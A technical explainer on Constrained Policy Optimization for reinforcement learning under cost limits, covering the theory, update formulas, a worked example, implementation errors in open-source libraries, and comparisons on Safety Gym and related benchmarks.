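# Constrained Policy Optimization and reinforcement learning under cost limits

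## Stating a task as a reward and a limit on cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It trains the system to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected amount of some unwanted behaviour near or below a limit set by a designer. It applies that limit at every update during training, not only at the end. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general-purpose algorithm for this problem with a guarantee of staying near or below the limit at each update. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested it on harder tasks and found that simpler methods kept to the limit more reliably.

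### Trial and error outside the simulator

A reinforcement learning agent, such as the controller of a robot, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the setting for CPO, that rule is a neural network. Training alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and adjusting the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designer only has to specify how to score behaviour, which for many tasks is much easier than specifying the right behaviour directly.

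An agent usually has to do something bad before the algorithm can learn that it is bad. This hardly matters in a simulator, but Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory, where a bad trial could damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping such harm within bounds during learning. Ray and colleagues expected this problem to grow. They doubted that simulators would represent interaction between people and AI systems well enough, so they expected more training to happen in the real world.

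They also conceded that standard agents with no model of their surroundings and no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". CPO trains agents of this type. Safe exploration in this literature therefore mostly means few unsafe events, and a reader who needs none will need a different approach.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function, which is a second signal that counts unwanted events, and a limit d. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, c₀, c₁, c₂ for the costs, and E for the average over everything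 that chance might bring. A policy π then has an expected reward and an expected cost:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The task is to find the policy that does the following:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

If there are several cost functions, each has its own limit. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, scales down later rewards and costs and keeps the infinite sum finite. At γ = 0.99, a reward or cost 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

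The theory is older than deep learning. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave it a unified treatment, motivated by engineering problems such as limiting delay while maintaining throughput. When the state space is finite and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy. A walking robot has dozens of continuous joint readings and unknown dynamics, so it meets neither condition.

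A simpler robot, from tests by Ray and colleagues, moves on a flat floor and earns reward for reaching a goal, which then jumps to a new place. Circles on the floor mark hazards. They do not obstruct the robot, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the robot may spend at most 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards on average. In an invented example, one policy cuts straight across and earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 60, a second earns 15 at a cost of 24, and a third earns 12 at a cost of 3. Under the CMDP, the first is not allowed and the second is better than the third, because it earns more reward and there is no credit for staying further below the limit.

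Ray and colleagues summed costs over the episode without discounting, while the 2017 paper discounted them, so the same limit d allows different behaviour in each. A robot that spends a steady 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards has an expected cost of 25 over 1,000 undiscounted steps, but 2.5 over an endless run at γ = 0.99. With discounting, a limit of 25 would let the robot spend a quarter of its time in hazards.

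A limit also changes what the best policy looks like. An ordinary Markov decision process has a best policy that picks a single action in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M limits has a best policy that randomises, using at most M more actions than a policy without randomness would. If the fast route to the goal costs 50 and the detour costs nothing, the best policy under a limit of 25 may take the fast route half the time. This policy meets the limit exactly, but it still sends the robot through 50 steps of hazard in half of the episodes, because the limit applies to the average cost and not to each episode.

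### What the designer has to decide

The designer must first decide what counts as a cost. Ray and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to any step with an unsafe interaction of any kind, and 0 to every other step. This is easy to interpret, but it treats knocking over a vase the same as hitting a moving obstacle. Separate cost functions with separate limits would distinguish the two, but the designer would have more limits to choose.

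The mathematics does not determine where to set the limit. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit belongs at that point. They therefore prefer a limit to a second objective that the algorithm keeps trading off against the first. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, pursuing several objectives under safety limits.

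The designer must also decide when the limit has to hold. The CMDP formula defines which finished policies are acceptable but doesn't restrict the policies the agent runs during training. That may be enough in a simulator, but the factory arm runs every intermediate policy on real equipment. CPO is meant to keep the limit during training too, and much of the disagreement about its worth is over how well it does so.

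### Trust regions

CPO reuses most of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm that does not account for costs. Both start from the advantage of an action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the policy from state s onward. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state. The same subtraction applied to costs gives a cost advantage, which is positive when the action has a higher expected total cost than the policy's average.

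An algorithm can estimate how good a changed policy would be by averaging the advantages of its actions over the states that the current policy visited. This estimate, called a surrogate, needs no new data. It becomes less accurate the more the changed policy visits different states, so it is reliable only for small changes.

The size of a policy change is usually measured by the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. In a given state, *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) defines it as the average of log(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)) over actions drawn from π, where π is the old policy and π′ the new one. Suppose the only actions are left and right, and the old policy turns left half the time. The divergence is about 0.02 if the new policy turns left 60 per cent of the time, and about 0.51 if it does so 90 per cent of the time. A trust region is the set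 of new policies whose divergence from the current one is below a small number δ.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) that a new policy's true reward is at least the surrogate minus a penalty that grows with the largest KL divergence in any state. An algorithm that maximises this lower bound at each update never lowers the true reward, provided its advantage values are exact. However, the penalty's coefficient is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. At γ = 0.99 this is nearly 40,000 times ε, which makes the updates tiny. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate inside a trust region. It limits the average divergence over visited states, because constraining every state separately would be impractical. These changes give up the strict guarantee, but in their experiments with simulated swimming,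 hopping and walking, and with Atari games, reward still tended to rise from one update to the next.

### Ways to impose the limit

The simplest approach drops the CMDP and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then run unchanged, and there is little reason to do more if someone already knows a good λ, but usually nobody does. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns "at most 25 hazard steps" into a value of λ that a designer could check before training. If λ is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Achiam and colleagues saw both failures on one simulated robot at penalties of 1 and 5. Even if λ suits the finished policy, the policies before it may still exceed the cost limit.

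A Lagrangian method lets the weight on cost adjust itself. The weight, written ν, is a Lagrange multiplier, and after each round of experience the algorithm changes it by this rule:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d))

The learning rate α sets how fast ν changes. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a measured cost of 65 raises ν by 0.4, and a measured cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The designer now states the limit directly and can add the rule to almost any existing algorithm. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) proved that algorithms of this type converge to locally optimal policies on finite problems. Their proofs cover limits on the worst outcomes or on the probability of a high cost, which are stricter kinds of limit than one on the average. But ν adjusts only after the cost has changed, and the agent can exceed the limit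 in the meantime. The proofs don't rule this out, because they concern the policy at the end of training.

CPO belongs to a family of constrained updates, which include the limit in the calculation of each new policy. It takes TRPO's problem, adds the condition that the surrogate for cost stay at or below d, and recomputes the multiplier from current data at every update. If a newly learned behaviour suddenly makes incurring cost more rewarding, the next update can therefore fully account for the change, without the multiplier lagging behind. However, each update takes more computation and relies on local estimates of cost, which may be wrong.

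An earlier method, described in Uchibe and Doya's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, a 2007 conference paper followed by a 2009 chapter of the same title, also changed the update itself. It took the direction that would most increase reward and removed the part that would push the policy across a limit. Once the policy had broken a limit, a separate correction moved it back. In the chapter's simulation, a two-jointed robot arm still touched a forbidden object early in training, but learned to keep away after about 1,000 episodes. Achiam and colleagues objected that the method cannot prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

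Linear programming required a small, known environment, Lagrangian methods guaranteed a safe policy only at convergence, and Uchibe and Doya's correction acted only after a constraint had been violated. Achiam and colleagues described CPO as the first policy search method for CMDPs that both guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training and works for any class of policies, including neural networks. Their abstract's more careful phrase, "near-constraint satisfaction", is more accurate because the algorithm they ran only approximates the update their theory covers.

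### Who writes the cost function?

This formulation takes the cost function as given. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that getting the cost function right is the hard part. The alignment problem is how to get an agent to behave as its user intends, and in reinforcement learning it shows up mainly as reward functions that look right but reward the wrong thing. Critics argue that a cost function can be wrong too, so constraints only move the alignment problem from one function to another.

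Ray and colleagues' test tasks illustrate this worry. In the easier version of the robot's goal task, a fragile vase stands on the floor, and hitting it adds no cost. A policy could break the vase in every episode and stay within its cost limit of 25. The omission is deliberate here, but a designer who forgot the vase would get the same result, and no improvement in the algorithm would reveal the mistake.

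Ray and colleagues' first answer to the objection is that nobody has to write costs by hand, because techniques that learn a reward function from human data, such as people's rankings of different behaviours, can learn a cost function too. This seems right, but a learned cost function can have gaps just as a written one can, and an agent pursuing reward will tend to find them.

Ray and colleagues' second answer is a conjecture that splitting a specification into "do"s and "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to carry over between tasks, and makes agents meet them more robustly. Learning algorithms generally need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem, and Ray and colleagues regard this split as part of that structure. They add that a reward learned for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, whereas a cost for hitting a person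 applies whatever the agent is building.

The example is persuasive for the rule but less so for a learned version of it, which would still have to recognise a blow from an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar room. Ray and colleagues did not test this. Their tasks all use hand-written costs, and they list transfer between tasks and learned specifications as future work. Achiam (2021) repeats the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and still calls it a conjecture.

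The thesis adds a different defence of explicit limits. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers routinely write down hazards and safety requirements, and Achiam thinks AI researchers are wrong to discard that practice on the grounds that specification is hard. He also says that the algorithm cannot supply the content of those requirements. Even the best constrained method, he writes, will not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice if nobody has first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers.

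## Computing a CPO update and its guarantee

Once a designer has set the cost function and limit, CPO must choose each new policy before measuring its cost, because all the data come from the current policy. It relies on an estimate of the new policy's cost and a theorem that bounds the estimate's error.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Write π for the current policy, π′ for a candidate, and A_C(s,a) for the cost advantage of an action under π. The surrogate for the candidate's cost is:

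L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1−γ)

The average is over the states that π visits, with later visits weighted less, and the actions that π′ would take there. Because the data contain π's actions instead, the algorithm multiplies each sampled advantage by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). Schulman and colleagues had noted that a surrogate of this form matches the true total in value and slope at the current policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the true total, but this does not establish how small the step must be.

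Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that fills this gap:

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + (2γε/(1−γ)²) · E[D_TV]

D_TV is the total variation distance between the two policies in a state, which is half the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over all actions. The bound averages this distance over the states that π visits. Each state has an average cost advantage for the actions π′ would choose there, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average over all states. It is the most the expected future cost from any state could change if π′ chose one action and π chose all the later ones.

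The proof starts from the fact that the difference in cost between the two policies is exactly E[A_C(s,a)]/(1−γ) when both the states and the actions come from π′. The surrogate takes its states from π instead, so its error is at most ε/(1−γ) times the shift in visited states, which is the sum over states of the absolute change in how often the agent visits each one. A different action at one step can alter every later step, and adding up these discounted effects shows that the shift is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance, which gives the bound.

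Trust regions limit the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance. D_TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the earlier example of a policy that turns left 60 per cent of the time instead of half, the KL divergence is about 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most about 0.1, which is also its true value. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so a limit δ on the average KL divergence limits the average total variation distance to √(δ/2).

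Unlike the TRPO theorem, the new bound uses the average divergence, so it applies to trust regions that people can compute. But ε still depends on the worst state, even if the agent rarely visits it.

### The guarantee and its size

The CPO update chooses the new policy as follows:

maximise E[A(s,a)] subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

A(s,a) is the reward advantage, and the averages again use states from the current policy. If the problem has a solution, Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper limits the true cost of the policy it selects:

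J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)²

Here d is the cost limit, δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the worst-state quantity calculated for the new policy. The result follows from setting the surrogate to its highest permitted value, d, and the average total variation distance to √(δ/2). The permitted excess does not build up across updates, because each update starts from the current policy's cost and again limits the surrogate to d.

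Proposition 1 bounds the loss of reward in one trust-region update by the same expression, with ε computed from reward advantages. The proof relies on being able to leave the policy unchanged, which has a surrogate gain of zero. CPO can do this only if the current policy already meets the limit. If the policy is above the limit, CPO may have to give up more reward to get back within it. The guarantee therefore applies to CPO only when the current policy is within the limit, although Achiam and colleagues write that CPO inherits it.

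Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in all their experiments. At these values, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 5,629ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1−γ) = 200. With a limit of 10, which they set for two of their simulated robots, the bound rules out nothing once ε exceeds about 0.034. That is about a thirtieth of the cost of one unsafe step, and a single state can be enough to make ε that large. If ε stayed at 0.034, reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ more than 36,000 times smaller. At these settings, Proposition 2 shows why small policy updates are safer, but it does not give a useful bound on the cost.

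The factor 1/(1−γ)² is the main cause. In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) showed that the reward version of the bound tends to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even after rescaling that keeps the true difference between two policies finite. Zhang and Ross (2021) proved the same defect in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*. Yet algorithms of this family tend to perform best with γ close to 1. Dai and Gluzman replaced one factor of 1/(1−γ) with a coefficient that depends on how quickly the starting state's influence fades, and their bound stays finite. This suggests that the original bound is too pessimistic for many tasks, but computing the coefficient requires the transition probabilities, which a robot's designer rarely has.

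Another update with a stricter guarantee subtracts a penalty from the reward surrogate and adds one to the cost surrogate, each proportional to the square root of the average KL divergence. If the initial policy meets the limit, every later policy does too, and reward never falls. But at γ = 0.995 the coefficient on the cost side is about 56,000ε, so the steps would be tiny. Achiam and colleagues therefore used a trust region, as in TRPO, and accepted the weaker guarantee of Proposition 2.

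Neither the strict guarantee nor Proposition 2 covers the CPO algorithm used in practice, which solves the trust-region problem only approximately and from samples. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend the theory to limits on the probability of a high total cost. They note that their bounds, like those for CPO, leave out any error in estimating advantages and costs from sampled runs.

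### The calculation in order

Each update begins by running the current policy, for 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the 2017 experiments. The algorithm uses these data to estimate the current cost and the reward and cost advantages. A setting controls how much each cost advantage estimate relies on the costs that followed in the data and how much on a neural network's prediction of them. On the four-legged and humanoid robots, relying wholly on the data made the algorithm greatly overestimate the cost gradient, which led to unsafe updates.

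The algorithm then computes two gradients with respect to the network's parameters: g for reward and b for cost. It also computes c, the current cost minus the limit, which is negative when the policy is within the limit. Optimising the surrogates exactly over thousands of parameters would be too slow, so CPO treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero there, so the first useful approximation is quadratic. Its coefficients form the Fisher information matrix H, which describes how strongly changes in the parameters change the policy's action probabilities. For a parameter change x, the problem becomes:

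maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

There are two multipliers, λ for the trust region and ν for the cost limit. This λ is unrelated to the fixed penalty in the previous section. Once the algorithm has both, the step is:

x = (1/λ)·H⁻¹(g − νb)

The multiplier ν subtracts just enough of the cost gradient to meet the limit, and λ scales the step to fit the trust region. A single cost limit needs no iterative solver. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, the multipliers when the limit restricts the step are:

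λ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + λc)/s

If the ordinary TRPO step already meets the limit, ν is zero and CPO takes that step.

H has a row and a column for every parameter. The four-legged robot's network has about 4,500 parameters, so H has about 20 million entries, and inverting H becomes impractical for larger networks. CPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by multiplying H by a series of vectors, without storing or inverting H.

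The linear and quadratic approximations can be wrong even when the multipliers are exact, so a backtracking line search recomputes the surrogates and the KL divergence at the proposed policy and shortens the step until they pass. In OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the search multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failure and leaves the policy unchanged after 20 failures. If the current policy is above the limit, the search accepts any step that does not raise the estimated cost, even if the cost stays above the limit. These checks use the data already collected, so they cannot detect errors that come from that data or from changes in which states the policy visits.

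Sometimes no step inside the trust region appears to meet the limit. This happens when c is positive and c²/s exceeds 2δ. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step:

x = −√(2δ/s)·H⁻¹b

The recovery step makes the largest predicted reduction in cost that the trust region allows, and a line search follows it too. Achiam and colleagues give the recovery rule and the closed-form multipliers only for a single limit, so a designer with several limits needs a numerical solver and a way to decide which violation to reduce first.

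### A worked example

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.02 and the cost limit is 25. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (0, 5), so both parameters affect reward but only the second affects cost. The trust region then allows steps of length up to 0.2.

At a current cost of 24.5, TRPO would follow g and take the step (0.12, 0.16), for a predicted cost of 25.3. CPO computes λ ≈ 17.3 and ν ≈ 0.45 and takes the step (0.173, 0.1). This step moves further along the parameter that adds no cost and less along the other, and gives up only 8 per cent of the predicted gain in reward. The table shows this result and those for three other starting costs.

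| Current cost | CPO step | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | (0.12, 0.16) | 24.8 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 24.5 | (0.173, 0.1) | 25.0 | +0.92 | 0.45 |
| 25.5 | (0.173, −0.1) | 25.0 | +0.12 | 1.15 |
| 27.0 | (0, −0.2) | 26.0 | −0.80 | none (recovery step) |

A policy whose cost is slightly above the limit does not need a recovery step. From a cost of 25.5, CPO can return to the limit and still gain a little reward. From 27, it cannot reach the limit in one update, because the trust region allows a cost reduction of at most 1. The recovery step lowers the predicted cost to 26 and loses reward, and reaching the limit takes at least one more update.

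A Lagrangian method changes ν more slowly than CPO, which needs no learning rate for ν. If ν starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.01 and the cost stays 0.5 above the limit, each update adds 0.005, so ν takes about 91 updates to reach the 0.45 that CPO computed in one. In practice the cost would change along the way. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but Achiam and colleagues warn that too high a rate makes the method overcorrect and behave too cautiously.

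### Adding a safety margin

Because the program relies on many approximations to the theorem, Achiam and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. Cost shaping provides it by adding a non-negative amount to the cost of each step and applying the original limit to the new total. Any policy that keeps that total within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" sets the extra amount to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, within 5 steps for the simplest robot and 20 for the others. The prediction comes from a small neural network that the algorithm retrains at every update. An unsafe step normally adds cost only when it happens, which may be rare in the data. The prediction also adds cost to the steps leading up to it, so the algorithm gets a smoother signal.

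The designer does not choose the size of this margin directly, because it depends on the predictor. If the predicted probability averages 0.02 per step at γ = 0.995, it adds 4 to the discounted cost and uses up 40 per cent of a limit of 10. Too many false alarms would make the agent needlessly cautious, and the predictor would add no margin for a danger it missed. Achiam and colleagues reduced the weight on the prediction to 0.01 for one task and left the prediction out of another, whose episodes lasted only 15 steps.

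### Errors in turning the formulas into code

The appendix to the 2017 paper minimises gᵀx, whereas the main text maximises it. The appendix also writes the trust region as xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the main text's factor of ½. To use the appendix's solution for the CPO update, a programmer must replace g with −g and δ with 2δ. Achiam's 2021 thesis repeats the appendix with both differences. In the main text of the 2017 paper, the dual problem for the multipliers has a term λδ/2 that should be λδ for the trust region used there.

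Forgetting to double δ only shortens the steps. A sign error matters more, because it can remove the cost limit from the calculation. OmniSafe's g points towards higher reward, but its source code computes ν as max(0, λc − r)/s, which is correct only for the minimisation in the appendix. With the worked example's numbers at a cost of 24.5, that formula gives ν = 0, so the update becomes the plain TRPO step, with a predicted cost of 25.3.

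The line search might still reject such a step, but OmniSafe also mixes units. It measures c over a whole episode, while b and the line search's cost check use per-step averages. In a 1,000-step episode, b is about 1,000 times too small relative to c, and c²/s is about a million times too large. The trust region can therefore appear to lie entirely on one side of the limit, so the program mostly takes TRPO steps below the limit and recovery steps above it.

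FSRL, another open-source library, has the correct sign but differs from the method in two other ways. It rescales every proposed step to length 1 before the line search, so λ no longer determines the step's size; in the worked example, the correct length is 0.2. The search then tries ten lengths, and if none passes, the code leaves the policy at the last one it tried instead of restoring the old policy. Experimental results from either library partly reflect these implementation choices, and running the worked example through the code is a quick way to find them.

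## Testing whether training stays within the limit

Even when the code is correct, only an experiment can show whether cost stayed within the limit during training. Researchers measure this in several ways, and which of two algorithms ranks higher can depend on the measure they use.

### What to measure

The final expected cost is the average cost per episode once training has ended. The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of environment steps. Safety Gym, the test suite that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, has a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which corresponds to a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Cost regret is the sum of the amounts by which cost exceeded the limit, and cost below the limit does not reduce it. The table shows all three measures for invented training runs of 100 episodes.

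| Cost per episode | Final cost | Cost rate | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 50 for 50 episodes, then 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 1,250 |
| 0 for 50 episodes, then 50 | 50 | 0.025 | 1,250 |
| 1 throughout | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |

The final cost leaves out the training period, which is when CPO is supposed to have its advantage. Regret is zero for a robot with a steady cost of 25 and for one with a steady cost of 1, although the first spends 25 times as many steps in hazards. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate because a lower rate always means fewer unsafe events per step. They conceded that it cannot distinguish a stable run from an oscillating one, and that a bad start may barely affect the average over a very long run.

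None of these measures distinguishes 25 brief contacts with a hazard from one stay of 25 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which does. For each episode, EMCC takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode's length. It then takes the largest fraction in each batch of episodes and averages these over batches. They calculate it separately for each third of training.

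In one test, Eckel and colleagues compared CPO with WCSAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The test used a simple two-dimensional task with 50-step episodes and a cost limit of 5. Both algorithms had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, and Eckel and colleagues concluded that CPO explored more safely. However, CPO's final policy had a cost of 8.28, above the limit, while WCSAC's had a cost of 0.01. The better choice therefore seems to depend on whether the harm happens during training or afterwards.

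EMCC can also be low for a policy that exceeds the cost limit. On the same task, a Lagrangian version of TRPO learned to drive straight through the forbidden area at a cost of 9 per episode, nearly twice the limit. Its EMCC was only 0.19 late in training, because the shortest way through takes few steps. EMCC also depends on batch size. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC one, and the worst of ten episodes will usually be worse than a single episode.

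Final cost is also prone to sampling error when it is measured on few episodes. On a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals, CPO's cost rate was 0.01, well below 0.025, but Eckel and colleagues measured a final cost of 42.6 against a limit of 25. The worst half of the test episodes averaged 85.2, twice the overall mean, so the other half must have had zero cost. There were only ten test episodes for each of three training runs, so a few bad episodes could account for the whole excess.

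### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the robot inside the strip. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

Constrained Policy Optimization reports results for a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid on these tasks, with no humanoid in Gather. Each result averages 5 training runs with different random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots. The paper compares CPO with TRPO and with a Lagrangian method that it calls primal-dual optimisation. For a fair comparison, the Lagrangian method uses the same trust-region steps as CPO, and the paper reports its results with the better of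 two learning rates for the multiplier.

TRPO broke the limit on every task, so the limits did conflict with reward. CPO brought cost close to the limit and held it there on all five tasks, and with the point mass it held cost almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it or overcorrected during training. With the ant in Circle, it roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough to prevent it. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

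On four of the five tasks, CPO limited the shaped cost described earlier, and the curves plot that cost instead of the true cost. A curve at the limit therefore implies that the true cost is at or below the limit, but does not show how far below. Achiam and colleagues plotted the true cost in a separate test of CPO with and without shaping. Shaping generally helped CPO stay within the limit and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Without shaping, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

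The fixed-penalty failures mentioned earlier occurred in the same paper's tests with the ant in Circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of shaped cost, the policy incurred massive cost, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without a search for the right penalty. A good fixed penalty for this task, if one exists, probably lies in the narrow range between 1 and 5.

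These results support the claim that CPO controls cost better than a Lagrangian method during training, at least on these tasks. However, Achiam and colleagues compared the methods using learning curves and did not report a cost rate or any other total covering all of training.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because researchers were testing their methods on different tasks and in different ways. It has three robots: Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and 12 controls. Each robot has three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box), and each task has two densities of obstacles, which makes 18 constrained environments. The obstacles include hazards, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot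 memorise a safe route.

They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. They divided each score by the score of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which, like TRPO, keeps policy changes small and ignores cost. For violations, they divided the amount by which a method's cost exceeded the limit by the same amount for PPO. With a limit of 25, if PPO's cost is 125 and another method's is 75, that method's violation is 50/100 = 0.5.

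| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, and compared reward and cost rate only among those that keep it. By this rule, CPO clearly ranked below both Lagrangian methods. It earned more than twice as much reward as either of them, but its final policies still had 59 per cent of PPO's excess cost, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for the Lagrangian methods. Its cost rate was also more than twice theirs, so it did worse during training too.

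CPO's violation was about 0.36 with both Point and Car. With Doggo it was 1.065, slightly more than that of an algorithm that ignores cost. The Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit with Doggo but earned almost no reward, so those results don't show that the robot can do its task safely. The results with Point are better evidence for these methods, because TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's reward with a violation of 0.014.

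### Why the results disagree

Ray and colleagues acknowledged that their 2019 result contradicted the 2017 paper. Unfamiliarity with CPO is an unlikely explanation, because Joshua Achiam was the first author of the 2017 paper and shared first authorship of the 2019 one. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tasks, but they did not test this separately and had also changed several other things.

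| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor for cost shaping | On four of five tasks | None |
| Units in the policy's hidden layers | 64 and 32 | 256 and 256 |
| Cost under the limit | Discounted | Undiscounted, per episode |
| Steps of data per update | 50,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 or 60,000 |
| Full-length episodes per update | About 50 to 3,300 | 30 or 60 |

With only 30 episodes per update, a few bad ones can noticeably change the average cost that CPO uses to choose its next step. The 2019 Safety Gym limit was also tighter than some of the earlier ones. If unsafe steps were spread evenly, it would allow 2.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe, compared with about 5 per cent under the 2017 limit for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. Ray and colleagues also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and cautioned against treating any of the results as the best possible.

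In the 2017 comparison, CPO nearly met the limit without the failure predictor. Removing the predictor therefore cannot by itself explain violations as large as those in Safety Gym, unless it matters much more on harder tasks. Nobody in these studies reran Safety Gym with the predictor restored.

Large networks do not seem necessary for the failure. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave every algorithm two hidden layers of 64 units in *GUARD*, a benchmark with robots ranging from a drone to a humanoid. CPO and a close variant kept their reward near TRPO's but had trouble learning safe behaviour on more complex robots, which Zhao and colleagues noted matched the Safety Gym results. However, they set the cost limit to zero, so a policy that incurs any cost is above the limit. Their experiments therefore mostly test whether CPO can get back to a limit rather than whether it can stay within one.

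Results from Eckel and colleagues give some direct support to the idea that the papers' rankings differ because of the task. They also used small networks, and set a cost limit of 25. On a version of Circle, CPO's final cost was 13.2 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 74.7. On the goal task, CPO's was 42.6 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 27.1. By final cost, the methods therefore ranked on each task as they had in the paper that used that kind of task. The evidence is weak, because neither method earned positive reward on the goal task, and CPO had the lower cost rate on both tasks.

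None of these experiments isolates the effect of undiscounted costs or smaller batches. Harder tasks remain the most plausible main cause, but how much each factor contributes is unknown.

### Newer test suites and reimplementations

Most later comparisons use *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. It comes with SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Besides navigation tasks, it has velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit.

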